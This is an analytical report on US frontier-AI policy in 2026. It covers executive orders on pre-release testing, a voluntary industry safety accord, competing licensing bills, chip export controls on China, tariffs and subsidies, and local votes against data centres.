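The US government has required reports from AI developers only briefly. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law on industrial supply, to make companies notify the Commerce Department of large training runs and report how they protected the models' weights and how the models did in safety tests. It gave officials no new power to stop a training run. In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but President Trump revoked the order four months later, before BIS had finished the rule.

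In June 2026 Trump signed an order of his own, which Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the administration's first direct engagement with testing frontier models before deployment. The National Security Agency, which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, administers classified tests of a model's hacking abilities. The agency's director decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model", according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*.

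A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. A draft in May had allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) by BGR, a Washington lobbying firm. By its own terms, the order does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", as quoted in Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

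### The September accord and its deadlines

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with Trump at the White House on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump compared the accord to a constitution, and The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon* describes it as "morally binding".

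The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed on some with the White House's Super Intelligence (SI) Force, a task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. By 31 December, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

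The timing is awkward because the companies will hire auditors a month before the standards are due. An auditor could help write the standards, but would then be checking its own work. Each company also writes its own standards, so two companies might both pass their audits by meeting quite different standards.

### How voluntary is it?

Skipping the June order's review is legal, but it risks attention from national-security officials and damage to a company's reputation, so taking part may be close to mandatory in practice, according to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity*. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic its export letter ten days after Trump signed the order, and the head of BIS later hinted that companies outside the voluntary process could face similar measures.

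The review also lacks some protections that a formal licence would have. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the government shares its test results only "as appropriate", has no deadline for responding, and keeps the record classified, so a developer can do little to contest a designation. In August, five Democratic senators sent a letter complaining of "haphazard" responses to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI (Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). They asked which officials decide on a model's release and how a company can rebut them, both of which a licensing law would normally specify.

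The audit pledge is much harder to enforce. The government hasn't announced a penalty for companies that miss the December deadline, and BIS would struggle to argue that failing to hire an auditor is an export issue. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue companies that deceive consumers, but it would have to show that the broken promise misled consumers about something that mattered. The administration therefore has considerable influence over when a model is released, but little over how its developer manages safety the rest of the time.

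### Three bills in Congress

In September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on a draft bill that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By December, three other bills had become prominent. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones, but none would override stronger state laws (Hashim, Irwin and Ford 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

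| Bill | When the government or a verifier steps in | Who tests | Power to block |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Continuing assessment of the largest developers | Licensed private verifiers | Emergency orders |
| SAFE AI Act draft (Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer) | Before a company uses a model internally or releases it | Government evaluators inside the companies | Commerce Secretary may block release; emergency orders |
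| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Before release | Licensed private verifiers | No release without approval |

The July version of the FRONTIER Act, set out in Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), uses the same threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations as California's law and divides developers into two classes by size. A "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. It must publish a framework, register, and undergo a yearly audit. A "very large" developer has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion. It must also retain an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the regulator that can see the developer's unredacted records at any time.

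The imagined company with $2 billion in revenue would need the yearly audit but not the permanent verifier. Because this test counts spending, it is better than California's at covering a laboratory that pays for training with investors' money. A company with almost no revenue would still fall outside both upper tiers, however much it spent.

The verifier judges whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary, who can suspend the model's development, internal use or release. A provisional order lasts 45 days. A final one lasts 90 days and can be renewed only with a new finding. The developer can demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to court. Breaking an order costs up to $10 million per violation per day.

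Under the bill, federal officials could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk only on these grounds and through these procedures. That would have made it harder to stop a model by private letter, although officials could still have cited a different danger, such as foreign espionage. The bill also defines reportable incidents more broadly than California does. It includes loss of control without requiring that anyone be injured, so it would probably have covered the break-in at Hugging Face.

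According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favours FRONTIER, the bill grew out of a draft of nearly 300 pages, the Great American AI Act, which critics attacked for overriding state laws. The July version would still have overridden the central parts of the California, New York and Illinois laws. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on LessWrong, criticises the bill for establishing the regulator's office in one line of its definitions, although the official in charge would have to write all the rules and license the verifiers.

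Private verifiers also have a conflict of interest if the company they judge hires them. Credit-rating agencies had this problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks that issued securities paid for the ratings. FRONTIER would deal with it through conflict-of-interest rules and an annual report by congressional auditors. The SAFE AI Act would avoid it by having the government do the testing.

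The outline of the SAFE AI Act came out on 19 November. Its sponsors promise civil penalties and emergency powers, and describe the bill as "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). It is the only one of the three with a formal Republican sponsor. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest because models would have to meet government standards and developers would be liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties.

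The bill would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre, limit how fast a company's models improve and require human oversight of AI research. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Another bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would only have CAISI track how far AI systems do such research on their own, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides.

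Most of the SAFE AI Act would not apply until 18 months after it passed. In that time, the compute needed for a given ability would fall almost fivefold if it kept halving every eight months, the rate Epoch AI estimated in 2024. The emergency powers would start almost at once, so for more than a year the Secretary could halt models without the testing system meant to identify which ones to halt.

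Senator Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It is the only one of the three that would normally require approval before release. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

### A wait before the next model

A licence for release doesn't cover a model that a company uses only for its own research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposes a law partly to address that gap. A company that trained a much stronger model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one. Amodei also wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories, and a government power to block risky training, but he opposes a general pause.

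The delay is meant to break a feedback loop. If each model speeds up work on its successor, an unnoticed fault in one model could pass to the next, and people would have less and less time to find it. Two or three months would let evaluators study the new model before developers use it to build another. A company that made two such leaps a year would wait a total of 120 to 180 days, but it could meanwhile sell the new model and continue its research with the old one. It would therefore lose less than it would from a pause of the same length.

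The proposal requires someone to decide when a model is "much stronger", and neither compute nor perplexity measures that well. A company could also release a series of improvements, each too small to count as "much stronger". To prevent this, the rule would have to require comparing each new model with the last one that evaluators cleared, not with its immediate predecessor.

### Should developers need a licence?

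The main argument for licensing is that some harms are too large to deal with afterwards. If a model helped someone start an epidemic, the losses could be many times what the model's developer is worth. The developer can't pay more than it has, so the threat of a fine or lawsuit would give it too little reason to be careful. Governments license new drugs and nuclear reactors for similar reasons.

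Licensing could also help careful companies. A developer that tests a model for three months loses customers to one that doesn't, so even managers who would like more testing have a reason to cut it short. A rule that applies to every developer removes that disadvantage. In September 2026 a coalition of campaign groups made a related argument in a letter to the Senate, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The groups said voluntary commitments reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to" and asked for binding government standards and compulsory independent audits.

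Opponents reply that large companies can turn such rules to their own benefit. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Scholars at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, have long argued that requiring permission in advance favours established firms, which can afford lawyers and compliance staff. Amodei's company would handle the paperwork better than a newcomer. But signers of the September letter include Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, which have no AI models to protect, so self-interest doesn't explain all the support for binding rules.

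How much a rule favours large firms depends on whom it covers. The California and New York laws have revenue tests, so they burden the largest developers and spare most of their smaller rivals. Requiring a licence of everyone who trains above a compute threshold would create a greater risk of regulatory capture, especially as the cost of reaching that threshold falls. Some companies also worry about the bills now in Congress. NetChoice, an industry group, objected that the audits in FRONTIER's predecessor could expose trade secrets, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

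Delay is a more practical problem. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on another proposal for a check before release, argues that such a check is only as good as the agency that runs it. An agency with too few testers must either delay models or approve them without adequate testing. The paper suggests that with only about five leading laboratories, government testers might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private ones. It also notes that other duties have little force unless developers are liable for severe harm, which is an argument for the SAFE AI Act's approach.

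Some critics think licensing aims at the wrong target. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that AI will transform society but expect the pace to depend more on people and organisations than on the models' abilities. They call for institutional reform and describe society's resilience as the most neglected defence against AI's risks. For example, a hospital with good backups and updated software is harder to attack with any model, including one that a foreign company released without a licence. This is a strong reason to spend more on defence but a weaker reason to do without checks on developers, since hospitals take years to replace their systems and a developer can test a model in weeks.

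A licensing agency could also misuse its power. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that officials at the Commerce Department's testing centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office (PBS News, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety*, 2026). Under a licensing law, the same centre's test results might decide whether a company could sell its main product. FRONTIER's expiring orders, hearings and court review protect against political pressure better than the current informal system does, and any stronger bill would need similar safeguards.

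### Government purchasing as pressure

Governments can also influence developers through what they buy. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that meet his administration's standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. Companies that don't sell to the government can ignore those standards, but few large developers want to give up government sales.

The Pentagon used this kind of pressure on Anthropic. In 2025 it had given Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic then sought assurances that the armed forces would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an enemy might sabotage military systems.

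A company given such a designation can lose more than its own contracts, because military contractors may have to stop using its products in their government work. Anthropic challenged two designations in separate courts. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

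The Pentagon reasonably wants to know that a supplier can't switch off or alter a system during a war, but it could have protected that interest by buying from another company. The designation went further and penalised Anthropic for its terms of sale. The appeals court's reasoning is also hard to reconcile with the safety laws, because much of what EU and California regulators expect of a responsible developer is the ability to correct or withdraw a model.

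## How the instruments help and hinder one another

In 2026 the US government licensed chip sales to China, paid for chip factories, taxed some chip imports and promoted American AI abroad. It also made Anthropic cut off its foreign customers. Each measure affects how well the others work. The best evidence is on how much export controls cost American companies.

### Lost sales and the money for research

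Sales to China help pay for the research that keeps American chip companies ahead, so a control meant to protect their lead could also shrink it. *Securing Technological Leadership* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) measured what happened to American suppliers when BIS put their Chinese customers on the Entity List or one of two similar lists. It compared each supplier with other American exporters to China of similar size in the same industry, from three years before the listing to three years after.

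For 156 suppliers between 2010 and 2022, share prices fell about 2.5% more than market movements would predict. The suppliers lost an average of $857 million in market value, or $130 billion in total. Their revenue, profits and employment also fell, and banks tightened lending. In a follow-up, Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli found that American investment funds with more money in these suppliers had weaker and more volatile returns.

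The suppliers also stopped selling to many Chinese companies that were not on any list. They ended 50 to 75% more of these relationships than comparable exporters did and formed 60 to 68% fewer new ones with Chinese customers, possibly because they feared a buyer would resell to a listed company. Over three years, they did not gain a significant number of customers in the United States or allied countries to make up for the loss.

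The study covers revenue, profits, jobs, investment and credit but not research budgets, so it supports only half of the argument. Capital spending did not fall significantly, which suggests that companies did not abandon their long-term plans. For the yearly comparisons, the economists included only suppliers whose share prices had reacted noticeably to the listing. Excluding the other 17 of the 156 suppliers may exaggerate the average harm, although the results were similar but noisier with all 156 included. Most of the listings also came before the broad chip controls of October 2022.

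Nvidia's recent experience is very different. In the year to January 2025, it earned $17.1 billion in China, 13% of its revenue. By the three months to October 2025, its data-centre sales there were "essentially nil" (Fortune, *Nvidia blows past revenue targets and forecasts continued strong demand*, 2025). The first licensed H200s, shipped in the quarter to July 2026, brought in less than 1% of $89 billion in data-centre revenue (Stan, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*, 2026).

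Lost Chinese sales, however, are clearly not limiting Nvidia's research. The company's total quarterly revenue doubled in the year to October 2026, from $57.0 billion to $115.8 billion. Its quarterly operating expenses, most of which pay for research and development, rose by 57% to $9.2 billion. In the same quarter it returned $28.1 billion to shareholders, about three times its operating expenses.

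Nvidia could replace its Chinese customers because AI companies elsewhere wanted more chips than it could supply. Makers of chipmaking equipment have fewer potential buyers, so the New York Fed's average is probably a better guide to their losses. Losing Chinese customers could also hurt Nvidia if the AI boom slowed and it had chips left over.

### A protected market for Chinese chipmakers

When American companies stop selling to a Chinese customer, other companies get the orders. Crosignani and colleagues found that listed Chinese companies replaced American suppliers with Chinese ones and bought more from existing suppliers in other countries. The Dutch company ASML, for example, sold them more lithography machines until its government restricted exports.

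Extra orders are especially valuable in chipmaking because costs fall with experience. Goldberg and colleagues estimated that costs fall by 22% each time experience doubles, so a foundry that quadrupled its experience would cut its costs by 39%. But SMIC's actual gain could be much smaller, because controls on equipment also keep Chinese foundries from learning from foreign suppliers and the estimate relies on data that end in 2019.

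Chinese companies have already taken most of their home market. Deng (2026) reports that Huawei and Cambricon, a Beijing chip designer, are set to dominate the market for chips in China's AI servers (*Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*). Analysts expect Chinese chips to supply 90% of the domestic market (Tom's Hardware, *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*).

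A company can have a large share of the market and still make few chips. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Independent estimates were several times higher, partly because Huawei had a stock of dies that TSMC had unknowingly made for it. In September, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading Ascend 910C chips in 2026. The *Financial Times* had reported early in 2025 that the yield of Huawei's AI chips was close to 40%, double the figure a year before.

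Huawei plans to make 600,000 910C chips, which would equal roughly 480,000 H100s because a 910C has about 80% of an H100's speed. OpenAI alone had more than three times that much computing power at the end of 2025. Chinese companies owned about a million H100-equivalents at that time, just over 5% of the world's AI compute. If the world's stock doubled in a year, they would need another million H100-equivalents to keep that share, about twice what Huawei plans to make. Cambricon, smaller Chinese designers and imports would have to supply the rest.

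Memory may now limit China's output more than processors do. Chinese companies stockpiled Samsung's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before the American limit of December 2024, but those stockpiles will run out. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) cites a Reuters report that CXMT, China's largest maker of working memory, would begin producing an advanced type of HBM by the end of the year, although only 20 to 30% of its chips worked. The figure for SK hynix is about 70%. At a yield of 25%, CXMT has to make four chips for each one that works, or 2.8 times as many as SK hynix.

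Protection from Nvidia has brought Chinese chipmakers customers, but they still do not have enough memory. No Chinese memory company yet produces HBM in volume. Huawei is already shipping HBM under its own name but has not said who makes it, according to *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026). Chinese designers raised the prices of new AI chips by as much as 50% in two months as memory became more expensive worldwide, according to *Китай в полтора раза поднял цены на чипы для ИИ* (CNews, 2026).

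China's chip companies are still improving. *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026) reports that Huawei has brought forward the launch of its next processor, the Ascend 960DT, by nine months to early 2027 and plans a new generation every year until 2029. The article appeared in the state newspaper *Global Times*, and a launch date gives little indication of how many chips Huawei will produce.

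A successful Chinese supply chain would also make AI training harder to regulate. Barnett argues in *The Closing Window* (2026) that governments can track new AI chips because so few factories make them, and that tracking would become much harder if production spread. An export control that secures a few years' lead may thus weaken a later agreement to limit dangerous training, unless China joins the agreement and lets others inspect its factories.

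### Scarcity, efficiency and open models

Chip controls may also push Chinese developers to use their chips more efficiently. A company short of chips gains more than a well-supplied one from an algorithm that halves the computing power needed for training. It also has a reason to publish its models' weights, because customers can then run the models on their own hardware.

Jin and colleagues found that developers in China increased their copying of public language-model code around US policy events more than American developers did. They also counted research papers and found that, after October 2022, China's output grew relative to America's in subjects such as compressing models, fine-tuning them cheaply and running them on small devices. This fits the theory, but they compared numbers of papers rather than each subject's share of a country's research. Chinese AI research was growing quickly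 overall, which would raise the count in every subject.

Their evidence on code also has a weakness, because they inferred developers' locations from the time of day and assigned every copy made up to hour 17 to China. If the hours are in universal time, as in GitHub's public records, the "Chinese" group includes the European working day and the morning in New York, so a reaction among European developers would look like one in China.

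A shortage of chips can't be the only reason developers publish weights, because Meta published its Llama models when it had hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips. Chinese developers also make large models. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, the weights alone would fill the memory of 20 H200s.

Kimi K3 also provides a recent measure of the gap between Chinese and American models. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how the British and American governments' AI testing centres tested its hacking ability.

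| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|
| Taking full control of vulnerable software, 41 tasks | 0 | About 20 |
| Average progress through a 32-step simulated company network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Completed attacks on that network | 1 in 10 | 6 or 7 in 10 for the strongest |

The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the comparison measures the models' ability rather than what an ordinary customer could do with them. The gap is much smaller on easier tests. Stanford's 2025 AI Index, which Jin and colleagues cite, found that the difference between open and closed models had shrunk from 8% to 1.7% on some benchmarks, though the open models included American ones.

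Efficient methods have helped Chinese developers keep up on common tasks, but not on the hardest ones that governments worry about. One would expect this gap if the controls were partly working, but also if Chinese laboratories were newer or had less money, and the test scores aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

### China's plans and American pressure

China began trying to replace foreign chips long before the controls. It set up its national chip fund in 2014, and its five-year plans made technological self-reliance a priority from 2016. When Huawei's sales rise after an American rule, the rise could come from the rule, from earlier subsidies or from Beijing's own pressure on companies to stop buying Nvidia. All three affect the same companies in the same years, and no one can observe what those companies would have sold without the controls.

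The American controls probably did more to bring Huawei customers than to build its suppliers' factories. China's own plans can explain much of the new capacity, because Chinese foundries also expanded rapidly in older types of chips, which American rules mostly left alone. Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market fell from 95% to 50% in four years, according to its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who was arguing against the controls when he gave the figures in May 2025. China's plans explain this change less well, because Chinese internet companies had preferred Nvidia for years despite their government's wish for self-reliance.

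### Sell weaker chips or deny them?

American officials used to try to stay a couple of generations ahead of rivals. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the United States must instead keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* treats Sullivan's argument as groundwork for the controls that followed a few weeks later. In July 2025, when the Trump administration allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 again, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued the opposite, that the United States should sell China enough chips that its "developers get addicted to the American technology stack".

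Dependence on Nvidia would come mostly from software. Developers write AI programs with CUDA, Nvidia's programming tools, so moving to Huawei's chips means rewriting and retesting code. Lutnick's side hopes that weaker Nvidia chips will be good enough that developers won't think switching is worth the effort.

| | Sell weaker chips | Deny them |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction if Chinese companies can buy the chips | Developers stay with CUDA, and Huawei has fewer customers | Companies buy from both, and China's total computing power rises |
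| Prediction if they can't | Huawei gains revenue and experience, then competes abroad | Low yields and scarce memory keep Huawei from filling the gap |
| Evidence against the prediction | Developers switch to Huawei even with Nvidia freely on sale | Huawei's output catches up with demand within a few years |

The effect of selling Nvidia chips to China depends on whether Huawei is short of customers or short of chips. Suppose Chinese companies want 1.5 million AI chips in a year and Huawei can make 600,000. If Nvidia sells them 500,000 H200s, Huawei still sells everything it makes, and China's computing power roughly doubles. If the companies want only 600,000 chips, most of Nvidia's sales replace Huawei's. The price rises and memory shortages of 2026 suggest that China is closer to the first situation, which favours denying it Nvidia's chips in the short run.

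The argument for selling concerns the longer run and has a different problem. Chinese developers can become dependent on Nvidia only if Beijing lets them, and Beijing knows from public speeches that dependence is the aim. Few of the chips that the United States approved for sale have arrived, partly because China's government discouraged companies from buying them, so the policy of selling has not yet had a fair test.

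How much weaker the permitted chips are also changes over time. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the recent loosening could cut the performance gap between restricted and unrestricted chips from 23.6 times to 3.54. They also found that the speed of Nvidia's fastest chips doubles every 1.43 years. At that rate, the gap under a fixed limit would grow back to about 7 times in the same period. A government that wants to keep Chinese developers dependent would therefore have to keep raising the limit, while one that wants to deny them fast chips could leave it unchanged.

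Critics of both approaches doubt that chips will stay a bottleneck. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that better algorithms, weak enforcement and a growing grey market have already undermined that assumption, and recommends adding compute thresholds and controls on access to models. The limits on Chinese memory suggest it is too early to dismiss hardware as a bottleneck, but the argument against relying on one control is sound.

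American policy may now move towards denying chips to China. China Books Review's *Before parity* predicted in June that the power of Anthropic's Mythos model would revive support for strict controls, and that China would see them as a breach of its truce with Washington. The Star's *Jensen Huang’s departure may signal tighter US controls on AI chip exports* (2026) made a similar prediction when Huang, the best-known advocate of selling chips to China, resigned in November. Huang returned as chief executive after 11 days and faces questions from Congress about export controls, according to *The Jensen Huang and Nvidia controversy* (Betz, 2026).

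### When subsidies and licences pull together

Export licences and subsidies can both help American customers get chips. Under the January 2026 sales cap, American customers get at least two eligible chips for every one that goes to China, and the policy also protects their share of foundry capacity. Grants for factories in Arizona and Texas add capacity.

Samsung and SK hynix face both the grant limits on expansion and the yearly equipment licences at their Chinese memory factories. The grant contract is harder to change but binds only companies that took the money. The licence requirement applies to everyone, but BIS can rewrite its terms in a day. Together, the two restrictions make it hard for either company to move advanced production to China, even if one administration relaxes licensing.

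The two conditions can also do harm together. Those factories supply part of the world's memory, so if BIS refused the licences during a shortage, memory prices would rise for American data centres too. CXMT could sell more of its ordinary memory at the higher prices and spend the profits on HBM.

Crosignani and colleagues suggest that governments combine export controls with measures that increase domestic demand for the restricted products, citing the CHIPS Act as an example. Factories subsidised under the Act buy equipment from companies such as Applied Materials and Lam Research, and these sales can replace some of the companies' lost Chinese orders. The Act does little for chip designers, which need customers for their chips rather than more factories to make them.

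### Tariffs on what subsidies pay for

A tariff on imported equipment can cancel part of a subsidy. If a factory in Ohio buys a $200 million lithography machine from ASML, the 35% tax credit lowers the company's cost to $130 million. A 25% duty would raise the price to $250 million, and the company would pay $162.5 million even if the credit also covered the duty. The government's net support would fall from $70 million to $37.5 million. The chip tariff of January 2026 doesn't cover such machines, although the investigation that led to it did.

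The same conflict affects data centres, which the administration wants more of in the United States. The CCIA, a technology lobby group, estimates that a 25% tariff without exemptions would raise their cost by 15.6%, or $1.56 billion on a $10 billion project. The tariff would apply only to servers that enter the United States, so an American cloud company could avoid it by building in Malaysia, where it can install advanced chips without a licence if the exporter reports the sale. A broad tariff could therefore move computing abroad.

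The present exemption avoids most of this problem. If officials replace it with relief for companies that invest in American chipmaking, TSMC's customers may benefit, but a data-centre company that makes no chips would depend on its suppliers' factories to qualify.

### Selling American AI to wary allies

In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports Program. Under it, groups of companies propose complete packages of chips, cloud services, models, security and applications for foreign buyers. The government can offer loans, guarantees and diplomatic support for the packages it selects, but they must still comply with export controls, which the Commerce Department also administers and can use to block sales.

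A complete package is convenient, but it gives the buyer more to lose if the US government intervenes. A hospital system that only rents American servers can change models, but one that has built its software around an American model on an American cloud would have few alternatives.

This risk materialized in June 2026 with the Commerce Department's order to Anthropic. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, President Emmanuel Macron of France said publicly that Europe's governments could not rely on AI that another country might cut off from one day to the next. They also describe dependent countries scrambling for guarantees and other suppliers. The order had no exemption for allies at first, and the department published no criteria that would help governments judge whether it might issue another.

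CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations, says European and Asian customers are looking for more predictable suppliers, including Chinese developers of open models. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* also predicts that countries will turn to China. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue in Lawfare that export controls can't stop frontier AI from spreading and that Washington should regulate it at home instead.

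It is unclear how many customers have left. Nvidia's revenue rose by 20% in the quarter after the order, but more than half of its data-centre sales went to the largest cloud companies, most of them American. Governments and hospitals also sign contracts that last for years, so a loss of trust would show up first in new contracts for models and cloud services.

Satellite navigation shows what such distrust can lead to. Until 2000 the United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate, and afterwards it kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, even though most of its governments were American allies. Woodward and Rogoyski think promises about AI are even less credible, because private companies own the models and have obligations to shareholders and creditors.

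Building a European alternative is expensive. The EU's seven planned gigafactories depend on about €10 billion of public money, but only about €1 billion is committed, according to Stan. Nvidia's data-centre business takes in about €1 billion a day. The gigafactories would also need chips, mostly from Nvidia. A country that stops trusting American models may buy more American hardware, so the June order could hurt Anthropic's exports while helping Nvidia's.

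Chinese open models are a cheaper alternative. A government that has downloaded the weights can keep using them whatever Beijing decides, but it has no guarantee of getting the next model. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that China could restrict future releases, for example if someone used a Chinese model to attack Chinese targets.

### Towns that refuse data centres

National governments can subsidise data centres and exempt their chips from tariffs, but in the United States local governments usually decide what companies may build on private land. Trump's July 2025 order on data centres speeds up federal permits and makes federal land available, but it doesn't override a town's zoning rules.

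On 3 November 2026 voters sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure on the subject, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). CNBC counted 41 measures to restrict construction, across 10 states. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, as Capital B reported in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). Opponents cited electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

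These votes cover a small part of the country, and campaigners tend to put a question on the ballot where opposition is already strong. But they fit a wider trend. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a University of Pennsylvania survey which found that opposition to local data centres had risen by 12 percentage points in four months, with opponents in both parties.

The federal tariff exemption may be making local opposition to data centres worse. It covers only data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of new power, and neighbours are most likely to notice and resist sites of that size. A company could spread the same chips over several smaller sites, but it would then need more local permits and might lose the exemption.

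When a town refuses a data centre, the project often moves to the next county after some delay. If enough towns refuse, companies may build more abroad. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required exempt American cloud companies to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. The November 2026 rule that replaced it has no such minimum, so if a town in Ohio votes against a data centre, the chips planned for it could go to Malaysia instead.
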